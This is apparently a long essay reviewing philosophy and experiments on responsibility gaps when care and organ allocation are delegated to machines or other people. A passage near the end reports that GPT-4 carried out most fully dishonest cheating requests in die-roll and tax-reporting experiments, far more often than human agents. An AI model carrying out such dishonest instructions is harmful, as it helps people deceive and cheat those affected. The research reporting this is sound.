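Matthias thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. By control, he means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives on the basis of them. With ordinary machines, this is enough to determine who is responsible. The maker tells the user how the machine behaves, and a user who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault because candles aren't supposed to explode.

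A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tall office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, in ways nobody could predict. The lift learns by trial and error and could not improve without making mistakes, so this mistake is not a defect. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he thought these weapons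 were too independent for their programmers to take the blame but not independent enough to take it themselves.

Matthias's medical example is closer to allocation. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers and accepted more false alarms as a result. When it diagnoses cancer in a healthy woman, Matthias thinks it unfair to hold the programmer responsible, because he did the best he could and everyone knew the program's limits.

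This example supports his critics. People decided how many false alarms were worth one detected cancer and chose to use the program where no pathologist could check it. Even if they decided well, the woman can still ask them why.

### Tracing the harm back to people

According to Danaher, most philosophers who propose a solution think people exaggerate how independent machines are. Sven Nyholm compares using a machine to supervising a person. A manager is responsible for the work she directs even though she doesn't control her staff's every movement, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who direct machines.

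Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also want to trace what machines do back to humans, but they first distinguish four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who takes on the duty to prevent harm. A hospital could close some of these gaps but not others. If patient B dies because of an unforeseeable error in a forecast, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the hospital can still put someone in charge of explaining the error and preventing the next one.

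In Oimann and Tollon's summary, Johannes Himmelreich also argues that a military commander who cannot control a particular harm may still control the risk of it. Suppose the nurses at a home-care office with 2,000 clients wrongly cut the hours of 5 in every 100. The director replaces their judgement with a learning system that wrongly cuts the hours of 3 in every 100. She has reduced wrong cuts from 100 to 60, but she can't know in advance who the 60 will be.

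Matthias thought statistics of this kind did not help to answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that the next one will. He is right that the director could not have foreseen the system's mistake about one particular woman, but she did know that about 60 people would lose care they should have kept. She can hire staff to look for them and set money aside to restore their hours. If she does neither, she is to blame for that, even though the system is unpredictable.

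Hindriks and Veluwenkamp similarly argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that a machine's harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that what matters is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. On this view, the director may have done nothing wrong by adopting the system, since 60 wrong cuts are better than 100, but she would still owe the 60 people a correction.

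Tracing responsibility for a mistake can lead to too many people. A vendor's programmers, the officials who bought the system and the nurses who enter the data may each have contributed so little that punishing any of them would be disproportionate. This is a serious problem for assigning blame but less so for repairing the harm, because the office can restore a woman's hours without working out each person's share of the mistake.

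### Whether there was ever a gap to fill

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the search for a way to bridge the responsibility gap because he thinks no gap exists. Danaher sets out Tigard's reasoning as two possibilities. If the machine cannot fittingly be blamed and no human has the right connection to the harm, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. If some human does have that connection, people can hold that human responsible.

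The first possibility is less reassuring than it sounds, because it accepts Matthias's main claim, that nobody is responsible, and denies only that this is a problem. Sometimes it isn't a problem, as when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Matthias gives this example himself and agrees that nobody is responsible and that society just bears the loss. But an office that installs a learning system to set hours of care has chosen to expose its clients to the system's mistakes, so nearly every allocation decision falls under the second possibility.

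Tigard also thinks that blame is only one part of responsibility. People hold owners to account for dogs that bite, and they can demand that a system do better in future. Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats the demand for an answer as one way people locate responsibility. By this standard, the Lebanese families who appealed against losing their food were both trying to get it back and establishing who had to answer them.

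Oimann and Tollon think the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about what responsibility is. Some philosophers hold that a person must *be* responsible, through control and knowledge, before others may hold her responsible. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that the practice of holding one another responsible, with its resentment and gratitude, comes first. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard in this second group, and they found nobody in it who believed in responsibility gaps.

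The second view seems risky for people who depend on an agency. If practice settles who is responsible, an agency whose clients had stopped expecting answers might no longer owe them any. The view's defenders reply that a reaction has to be fitting, not just common, so a client too tired to be angry would still have good reason for anger, and the agency would still owe her an answer.

### Committees and programs

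Long before they had computers, groups could produce results that no member wanted. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses how this happens when people vote on the reasons for a decision. Suppose three officials may cut a woman's hours only if her health has improved and her family can help at night. The first official believes both, the second believes only that her health has improved, and the third only that her family can help. A majority accepts each condition, so the woman loses her hours, although two of the officials would have left them alone. Those two can each point to their votes and say that the cut was not their doing.

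One answer is that the office itself is responsible. Christian List, who has written on the responsibility of groups, suggests that some AI systems may be enough like group agents to bear a certain form of moral and legal responsibility too. That would remove the responsibility gap by making the machine one of the responsible parties.

This is of little use to someone who has lost home care. An agency can restore her hours from its budget and change its rules, but a program has no budget or rules to change unless people give them to it. A formula with a cut-off at 1.23 is also nothing like an agent. List's comparison is more helpful as a reminder that the hospital or agency is already a group that can be responsible when none of its members clearly is. The man in Nebraska who lost 35 percent of his funding sued the state without first having to find out which employee had chosen the criteria.

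### Answering for harm that is not one's fault

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that there may be nobody to blame but argues that people must still take responsibility. For example, if a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not do it and may have had no way to foresee it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would fail to understand something about being a parent.

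Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post for a wider audience on the Blog of the APA, calls this connection "moral entanglement". It exists where part of someone's identity is so tied to another person or thing that the limits of their agency become unclear. Developers and the employees of an institution that uses a system are entangled with it through their professional roles. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and try to repair them. If nobody can explain how the system decides, they should replace it.

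An official who tells the Nebraska father that the assessment tool should work better is responding like an uninvolved stranger. The father can reasonably expect more from the department that adopted the tool, even if no one there was careless.

It is hard to decide how far entanglement extends. Goetze thinks citizens are entangled with their state, which would mean that more than a million Nebraska voters owe the father something, even if none of them has the job of calling him. Entanglement explains why blameless people can owe an answer, but an institution still has to assign someone to give it.

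### People whom nobody can reach

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) think that philosophers have paid too much attention to knowledge and control. Psychologists have found that people often do not know why they acted as they did, yet people still hold each other responsible. Vallor and Vierkant describe a clinician who misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled. She cannot say afterwards how she missed it, but both of them know that she must answer for it. His pain may also affect her, and she may check her guesses with a colleague next time.

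In Vallor and Vierkant's second case, the patient uploads his test results and an automated system makes the same mistake. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of the system's output but never meets patients, and neither do the engineers and data scientists on the team. None of them has an obvious duty to answer this patient. Vallor and Vierkant then imagine that a single doctor had invented, built and used the system. She would plainly have to answer for the mistake, even if she could explain it no better than the team could. So the team's duty is unclear because its members have no relationship with the patient.

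For Vallor and Vierkant, responsibility works between people who can affect each other. The person harmed can reproach the person who did it, who may feel ashamed and change. They call the lack of this mutual exposure a "vulnerability gap". A machine feels no shame, but they think it matters more that large organisations put the people who could feel it out of reach. At an airline desk, for example, a stranded passenger can shout at an agent, who may be hurt by the anger but did not cause the problem and has no power to solve it.

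The home-care clerk is in the same position as the airline agent. The committee that wrote the formula is in the opposite position, since it can change the number of hours but never hears from the woman who lost 16 of them. It should matter little to Vallor and Vierkant whether a computer learned the formula or a committee wrote it. They admit that corporations and bureaucracies already had this fault, though they think AI is making it worse. They do not claim to have a full solution.

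Contact with patients can also bias decisions. A surgeon who dreads an angry family may find reasons to favour their relative over a patient who has no family. Vallor and Vierkant want people's reactions to be proportionate and aimed at the right person, but that isn't enough to protect a ranking from this kind of bias. A transplant committee could avoid contact with patients while ranking them, then meet some of those it turned down when it next reviews how much weight to give waiting time.

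### Formulas that are easy to trace and easy to hide behind

Oimann and Tollon note that philosophers have mostly argued in general terms, and about weapons and self-driving cars. Allocation differs from both. Matthias was writing about machines that learn, especially those that keep learning while in use, and he did not think conventional programs created a responsibility gap. Someone who writes a program line by line can explain and correct it, and Matthias says others can rightly hold that person responsible for anything it does wrong. By his own standard, then, the formulas in Arkansas and Nebraska leave no gap.

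He names the programmer because he is thinking of faulty machines. In an allocation system, the fault may lie elsewhere. Suppose the right weight on waiting time is 0.2, so B should have come before A, but A gets the liver.

| What went wrong | B's score | A's score | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk entered 4 months of waiting instead of 14 | 7.8 | 9.4 | the clerk, or whoever decided not to check entries |
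| A programmer typed 0.02 instead of 0.2 | 7.28 | 9.04 | the programmer, or whoever tested the program |
| The committee chose 0.1 | 8.4 | 9.2 | the committee |
| The forecast gave B 6 years instead of 7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | possibly nobody, if the records were good |
| The system learned a weight of 0.1 from surgeons' recent choices | 8.4 | 9.2 | whoever let it change the weight without approval |

The last row is the closest to Matthias's lift. Nobody chose 0.1, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it, but the hospital could have required a person to approve each new weight. A large neural network would have no single number to approve, though staff could still try each new version on sample patients before using it. Matthias thought useful machines would have to keep learning while in use because their surroundings keep changing. That may be true of lifts, but the moral importance of waiting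 does not change from day to day, so a hospital loses little by keeping its system fixed between reviews.

Even with a fixed program, it can become hard to trace who is responsible. The military programs that worried Weizenbaum had outlasted the teams who wrote them. Goetze thinks the responsibility gap affects many computer systems without AI, because many people work on them and the harm comes much later. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI problem is either this old problem of many hands or a question about group responsibility. Even Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that societies had already "sleepwalked" into a much bigger gap than the one AI creates. Records like those Weber's offices kept would make responsibility easier to trace.

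A fixed formula is easy to trace because it determines the result, but this also makes it easy for people to disclaim responsibility. The home-care nurse and clerk can truthfully say that they did not decide on the cut, and a client who hears only from them may conclude that nobody did.

Banning learning machines or paying victims from an insurance fund would be sensible if responsibility had disappeared, but neither would do much about a formula like Nebraska's. The formula does not learn, so the ban would not cover it, and an insurance payment would leave the cut-off at 1.23 for the next person. If the institution is responsible and denies it, the remedy should make that denial harder. The institution could state in every refusal who set the cut-off, why, and who can reopen the case. The official it names must be able to change the result, or she will become a moral crumple zone, blamed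 for a formula she does not control.

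## Whether people who delegate feel and act less responsible

The home-care nurse and clerk can truthfully deny responsibility for the cut, but that doesn't settle whether people in their position also feel less responsible for it or behave worse. Bandura's account of moral disengagement predicts that they will, and Danaher's case for delegation depends on them feeling at least some relief.

Economists and psychologists have studied delegation to both people and machines. Some studies measured how responsible delegators said they felt, some how delegators behaved, and some how severely other people punished them. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others, since a director could feel terrible about a cut, make it anyway and escape blame.

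### Leaving an unfair choice to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, which they later exchanged for money. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let B choose, and B gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

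When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he left the choice to B and B was unfair, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players seem to have anticipated this, because 56 percent of As delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 percent when they could not. When other students played the game ten times with changing partners, the players disadvantaged by the unfair split did not learn to blame A more, and As delegated more often as the rounds went on.

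Fear of punishment cannot explain why 17 percent of players delegated when there was no punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these players may have wanted the larger payment without having to see themselves as greedy.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair split four times in ten. When the die picked the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. So he could shift some blame to chance, but less than he could to a person. Nobody can punish an allocation program either, but unlike a die, it seems to weigh one claim against another, as a person does. The die experiment therefore doesn't show how much responsibility people can shift to a program.

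### Mosquito nets or vitamin A

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a choice closer to an allocation decision. Across two studies, they gave 5,639 people a choice between two charities. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, while a $7 donation would buy vitamin A for seven children, who might otherwise die of a deficiency. When the choice was real, they made the donation for about one participant in ten.

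Participants could decide for themselves or delegate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a possible delegate, either an AI or another participant whose own choice would then count for both. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of person who served as the human delegate.

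Most people in both studies made the decision themselves. In Study 1, which had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 6.75 percent to a person. Delegation did not clearly depend on whether they were choosing which donation to make or which of two donation vouchers to destroy. In Study 2, which used samples chosen to resemble the German and American populations, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to a person.

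Hüholt and Szech tested whether participants delegated to a person less often than to an AI because they didn't want to burden a stranger. In a study of another 592 people, they told some that the other participant had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. This reassurance barely mattered, as 11.6 percent delegated to a person with it and 11 percent without it, while 18.6 percent delegated to the AI.

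In Study 2, the researchers also randomly varied whether the donation was real or imaginary.

| Available delegate | Delegated a real decision | Would delegate an imaginary one |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Real stakes made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech had expected the increase for AI but not the decrease for people. They suggest that handing a real moral choice to a stranger looks like evasion, because the stranger is no better qualified to make it. Delegating to an AI is easier to justify, since someone who knows little about the AI can suppose that it will decide better.

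Participants' opinions of AI fit this explanation. All participants, including those who had no AI to delegate to, rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. People who could delegate a real donation to an AI also rated AI slightly higher on feelings such as compassion and guilt. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so existing differences in opinion about AI are unlikely to explain the pattern.

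The shift was small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale. It is still a problem for Danaher, who would allow people to delegate a tragic choice only if they are confident that the system is reliable. If wanting to escape a choice makes people more confident in the machine, those who most want to escape it are poorly placed to judge whether the machine is reliable. A home-care director who dreads making cuts should probably ask somebody else to evaluate the formula.

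### Whether delegating lowered their sense of responsibility

After choosing, participants in Study 2 rated how much responsibility they wanted, how responsible they felt for the outcome, and how much of a moral obligation they had to make the decision. Hüholt and Szech averaged the three ratings into a score on a five-point scale. People who delegated to another participant scored 0.76 points lower than those who had that option but decided for themselves. The gap was about one point when people could delegate to an AI instead.

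Participants chose whether to delegate, so these gaps do not prove that delegating made anyone feel less responsible. Someone who cares little about either charity may be more likely both to hand over the choice and to report little responsibility for it. Wanting less responsibility is also more plausible as a reason to delegate than as a result of delegating. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first.

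A fairer comparison includes everyone who was offered a particular delegate, whether or not they used it, because the researchers assigned the offers at random. The averages below are calculated from the regression results and delegation rates that Hüholt and Szech report, and combine real and imaginary donations.

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
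| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 | 3.83 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 3.85 |

The averages for everyone are almost the same, although 50% more people delegated when they were offered an AI. If everyone in the AI group would have rated themselves 3.97 after keeping the decision, and delegating lowered a person's rating by a full point, the group would have averaged about 3.69. The AI may have mostly attracted people who already felt less responsible, leaving a more committed group among those who decided for themselves. Alternatively, turning down an AI may have made people feel more responsible, which could have hidden a real drop among those who accepted. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, but it gives no sign that offering people an AI instead of a human delegate made them feel less responsible on average.

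The reasons people gave for delegating are also ambiguous. In Study 1, 12 of the 400 people offered a human delegate said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 13 of the 400 offered the AI. These were 44 percent of those who delegated to a person but only 19 percent of those who delegated to the AI, because more people delegated to the AI. The lower percentage therefore does not clearly contradict the idea that AI is especially good for shedding responsibility. The number who expected the delegate to make a better decision changed more, from 1 with a human delegate to 30 with the AI.

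The AI attracted extra delegators who said they trusted its judgement, but hardly any more who said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that claims of trust often hide a wish to hand over responsibility, since participants had no information on which to base their trust. That may be true of some participants, but others may sincerely think that a computer would compare two charities better than a random stranger, which is plausible. When participants in Study 2 picked their reasons from a list, those who delegated to AI were about as likely to choose handing over responsibility as those who delegated to a person.

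People were also more likely to delegate when they found the choice difficult. In Study 2, 41 percent of those who found it very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8 percent of those who found it very easy. This suggests that many delegators were not simply indifferent, and it gives some support to Danaher's view that people want help with hard choices in particular. However, spending a few minutes choosing between two good charities is much easier than telling a patient she will not get a liver, and these participants did not have to justify their choices to anyone.

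### Sharing a decision with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) randomly assigned 399 participants in Jena, mostly students, to play a game in which people decided alone, with another person or with a computer, so participants did not choose whether to delegate. The person deciding could give everyone 5 units of money, or take 6 and leave the recipient with 1. When two decided together, the unfair split took effect only if both chose it. The computer chose it as often as human partners had in earlier games, and participants knew this.

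On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. Sharing it with a computer instead of a person made almost no further difference, which is the study's well-known null result. Combining the two comparisons puts people who shared the decision with a computer about 16 points below people who decided alone. Because participants did not choose which version to play, this is better evidence of cause than the charity study provides.

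The lower ratings may have been accurate. Each decider could block the unfair split but could not impose it, so each had less control than someone deciding alone. A surgeon who can decline a liver but not redirect it is in a similar position, and she may be right to feel less responsible for who gets it than if she had chosen the recipient.

People who shared the decision also did not clearly feel less guilty or choose the unfair split more often. When they were asked about the recipient's payment rather than the outcome in general, the drop in responsibility was smaller and could have been due to chance. With about 60 deciders in each version, the study could have missed moderate effects. It still suggests that people can feel less responsible for a decision without caring less about the person it disadvantages.

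Computer and human partners did differ in one respect. In the computer version, the computer chose on behalf of a third participant, who had no say but received the same payment as the decider. Deciders felt about 19 points more responsible for this person's payment than for that of a human partner who could choose. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier version of the research, reported that having a machine partner strongly affected perceived responsibility, whereas the 2018 paper reports no effect. Conclusions in this area can evidently depend on which question about responsibility a researcher emphasizes.

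### When the machine makes people feel more responsible

Some evidence suggests that working with an AI can instead increase the responsibility people assign to a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people in four studies imagine a two-member team that processes bank loans. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, and nobody can tell which member caused it. Participants rated how responsible a human member was on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

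People hold a human more responsible for working with an AI than with another human, even when they imagine being that human themselves. In one study, people who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 55.6, compared with 45.3 for those who imagined working with a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, since people usually look for somebody else to blame and many distrust AI. They attribute the result to perceived autonomy. People think of an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they hold the human teammate responsible as the one who could have questioned it.

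This is evidence against the assumption that AI always gives people an excuse. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment with real consequences, because participants only imagined being responsible for a discriminatory loan. The researchers also did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which would have protected against choosing the most favourable analysis later. They compared an AI teammate only with a human one, so the studies do not show that people working with an AI feel more responsible than people working alone. A caseworker might feel more responsible for an error she shares with software than for one she shares with a colleague, but less than for an error she made alone.

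The two 2026 studies may also be compatible because they asked about different moments. Hüholt and Szech questioned people who had just avoided a choice and would never learn the result. Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to imagine that harm had already happened. People might gladly give up responsibility beforehand and feel responsible again once they see who suffered. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people at both moments.

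People may also feel that a decision is their own even when a machine has changed their minds. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia worked through 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers, and answered after hearing four of them. Others answered after hearing what they believed was an AI but was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what most people would normally choose.

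When the supposed AI gave a sentence or two of reasons, it swayed participants about as much as the human group did. Without reasons, it swayed them less. People who had agreed aloud with the human majority gave a different answer on their private forms more than half the time. Among those who heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6 percent of answers differed, so they seem to have meant what they said.

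In interviews afterwards, some of these participants still regarded the decisions as their own. One admitted to having had "something of a hint" but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The researchers did not measure responsibility, and each group had only about 40 people. Still, the interviews are encouraging for supporters of AI as an aid to deliberation, though less so about the quality of that deliberation. A surgeon could take full responsibility for a choice without realising how much of it came from the system, and a survey of how responsible she felt would not detect this.

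### Asking a machine to cheat

Feeling less responsible matters more if it leads people to treat others worse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on behaviour, with 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money if a higher number was reported. Some reported the number themselves, while others instructed a machine to report it for them. The figures below come from an account of the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

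| How people reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly honest or dishonest player's data to train the machine | about half |
| Set a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is plainly a lie. With the last method, they only had to move a setting towards profit. The researchers found the same effects of vague instructions when participants had no choice about delegating, so the results do not depend on dishonest people choosing to use a machine.

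These participants were cheating for their own gain, whereas an official who cuts someone's care usually keeps none of the money, and the cut can be honest and lawful. The 84 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many officials would set an unfair goal for their software. But the effect of vagueness may well carry over to officials. A director can tell a learning system to reduce spending by a tenth without specifying whose care should go, while writing a formula requires specifying what will make the woman lose her 16 hours. If the comparison holds, agencies have a reason to state their weights and cut-offs openly, apart from what they owe their clients.

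The experiments also tested whether human agents and language models would carry out dishonest instructions written by participants. Participants did not consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models carried out dishonest requests far more often. In the die task, human agents carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest requests, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

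This supports the earlier point that paper offices give clerks chances to refuse. The evidence concerns dishonest orders rather than harsh ones, and newer models may refuse more often than GPT-4 did. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task was the most effective safeguard Köbis and colleagues tried, though it usually only reduced compliance.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent used ChatGPT anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others did.

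As in the charity study, people chose whether to use the AI, so it might have attracted stingier people. But Tontrup and Sprigman report that people with more generous social attitudes were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which weakens that explanation. Such people would normally feel worse about keeping the money, so they had more to gain from an excuse. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it. These findings are the clearest suggestion in any of these experiments that a machine can help considerate people act less generously, but confirming it would require a comparison in which the researchers decided who used the AI.

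### How others judge people who rely on a machine

An institution can escape responsibility in practice if outsiders judge it less harshly, whatever its staff feel. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked 633 Americans to judge people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity. Some of these people had received advice from a human or from GPT-4, and the judges knew what the advice was. A judge could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and each point spent took three away from the person being judged.

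| What the selfish person had been advised | Points judges spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| To be selfish, by a human | 4.35 |
| To be selfish, by AI | 4.33 |
| To be generous, by a human | 6.21 |
| To be generous, by AI | 6.03 |

Judges punished people no less for following AI advice than for following human advice, which counts against the idea that AI advice is a better excuse. But selfish advice from either source reduced punishment by about a fifth compared with no advice. Judges also held people slightly more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, by about two points on a 100-point scale, though this result came from an exploratory question and not one of the study's main tests.

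People who ignored advice were punished more, even when they did the generous thing. Judges spent 2.24 points punishing someone who gave to the charity against human advice, compared with 1.92 for someone who gave without any advice. The difference was small, but if supervisors and courts react the same way, staff have a reason to follow recommendations. A nurse who overrides the program and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with, whereas one who follows it can point to the recommendation.

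Judgements of people who hand over the whole decision are less consistent. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a human. But Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers gave smaller rewards to people who delegated to a computer, whatever the outcome. Participants in that experiment could choose either kind of delegate, and 73 percent chose the human. Each participant in Hüholt and Szech's study was offered only one kind, so their greater willingness to use the AI does not mean that they would have picked it over a person.

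Human intermediaries can receive blame even when they have little power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) extended Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment to cases in which the delegate could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People who delegated still received less punishment than those who made a selfish choice directly, and powerless delegates received more punishment than when the other player chose. That did not happen when the delegate could only start a random draw.

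The home-care office could exploit this. If the program fixes the woman's hours at 24, the clerk has no more choice than someone starting a draw, and clients may see no point in blaming him. If he can choose whether she loses her morning or her evening visits, he seems to have made a decision, even though he could not have prevented the cut. A little discretion might therefore make him a better moral crumple zone for the director than none. Giving staff a say protects clients only if the staff can change what matters most, such as the number of hours.

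### What the experiments have not tested

The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not surgeons, nurses or caseworkers making allocation decisions in their jobs. Most made a single decision or judged a brief scenario, and none met anyone who lost food or care because of their choices. A nurse who delivers bad news every week might get used to it, as Bandura's prison guard did, or might feel more responsible as she learns what losing care does to people.

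The participants also delegated in a different way from most people who work with allocation systems. In the charity study, each person chose whether to give up her own decision. Managers made that choice for the home-care nurse when they introduced the formula and told her to use it. An experiment on people who choose to delegate may not apply to people who are told to use a system, and it does not show how a whole institution will behave.

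None of the studies compared a computer with a paper formula that produced the same results. That comparison would help answer the objection that software only continues what bureaucracies were already doing. Kirchkamp and Strobel found that human and computer partners had similar effects, which suggests that the objection is at least partly right. But their computer was a simple device with known odds, and people may regard a system described as assessing need quite differently.

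The researchers measured feelings, choices and punishments. Their largest omission was forward-looking responsibility, meaning whether people who had delegated later checked the result, corrected mistakes or explained the decision to those who lost. Hüholt and Szech's participants could not have done any of this, because they never learned what the delegate chose.

An agency could use practice cases to test whether caseworkers feel and act less responsible when a program sets clients' care hours. It would randomly assign caseworkers either to set the hours themselves or to receive them from the program. Some files would contain an error, such as a form that says a man never wanders but omits that he cannot walk. The agency would then count how many errors each group corrected and how often they asked to speak to the client. A staff survey alone would not be enough, because caseworkers using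 the program might feel fully responsible yet correct fewer errors. If they felt less responsible but corrected just as many, clients would be little worse off.

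## Whether delegation weakens empathy, and whether fair allocation needs it

A caseworker could correct every error in her files and still stop noticing how losing care affects people. Critics of automated allocation expect this numbness and count it as a harm in itself. Others think empathy makes people choose unfairly, in which case an office might allocate care more fairly with less of it.

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for different things, so their findings are easy to misread. Some measure how strongly a person responds to the sight of someone else's pain. Daniel Batson, who has run experiments on altruism for decades, studies "empathic concern". His essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), defines it as an emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes it as "feeling for, not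 feeling as, the other".

### Hurting someone under orders

In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of volunteers who were giving another volunteer real electric shocks. According to the University of Amsterdam, there were 60 rounds, and participants earned €0.05 for each shock they gave. In some rounds they decided for themselves whether to give one, and in others the experimenter told them what to do.

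Participants rated the shocks as less painful when they were following orders, even though they knew the shocks were equally strong either way. Under orders, they also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to other people's pain, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. They felt less responsible, and a pattern of brain activity associated with guilt was weaker.

The pain ratings are the most worrying result for allocation. They suggest that following an order can change how bad the harm looks to a person, as well as how guilty they feel about it. A nurse who only reports a cut in care might believe that a night without help is not so hard on the woman in bed.

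But an order from a person is only an analogy for a result from a program. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* describes a similar experiment in which the experimenter stood by the table and looked straight at the participant while giving orders, but looked away when the participant chose freely. The Psychologist suggests that people may turn down their empathy because defying someone in authority could get them hurt or damage their careers. With a score, that pressure would come from the nurse's manager rather than the program, so the analogy is closer in an office that disciplines staff for departing from the score.

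Like Bandura's soldiers and executioners, the participants caused harm they could have avoided. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* points out that most brain research on obedience has used civilians, usually students.

### Giving orders to a robot

In a later series of experiments, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants sent the order for a shock and watched it being carried out. In some rounds they chose freely, and either a person or a simple mechanical device pressed the button. In the others, they passed on the experimenter's order to a person.

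In one experiment, 48 people rated how responsible they felt. For 31 of them, researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the victim's pain. The last column shows how much larger one part of this response was when the victim received a shock than when there was no shock.

| What the participant did | Felt responsibility (%) | Extra response to a shock (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
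| Chose freely, robot carried it out | 86.2 | 8.5 |
| Chose freely, person carried it out | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Passed on an order to a person | 55.8 | 5.4 |

People felt more responsible, and responded more strongly to the pain, when they commanded a robot than when they commanded another human. Caspar and colleagues think this is because people can shift responsibility onto another human but not onto a device with no intentions of its own. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people hold a human more responsible when that person's teammate is an AI.

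The brain result is less certain than the ratings. A brain-scanning experiment with almost the same design found no difference between the three roles, though it had only 23 usable scans and could reliably detect only very large effects. Participants' ratings of how painful the shocks were did not differ between roles in either experiment.

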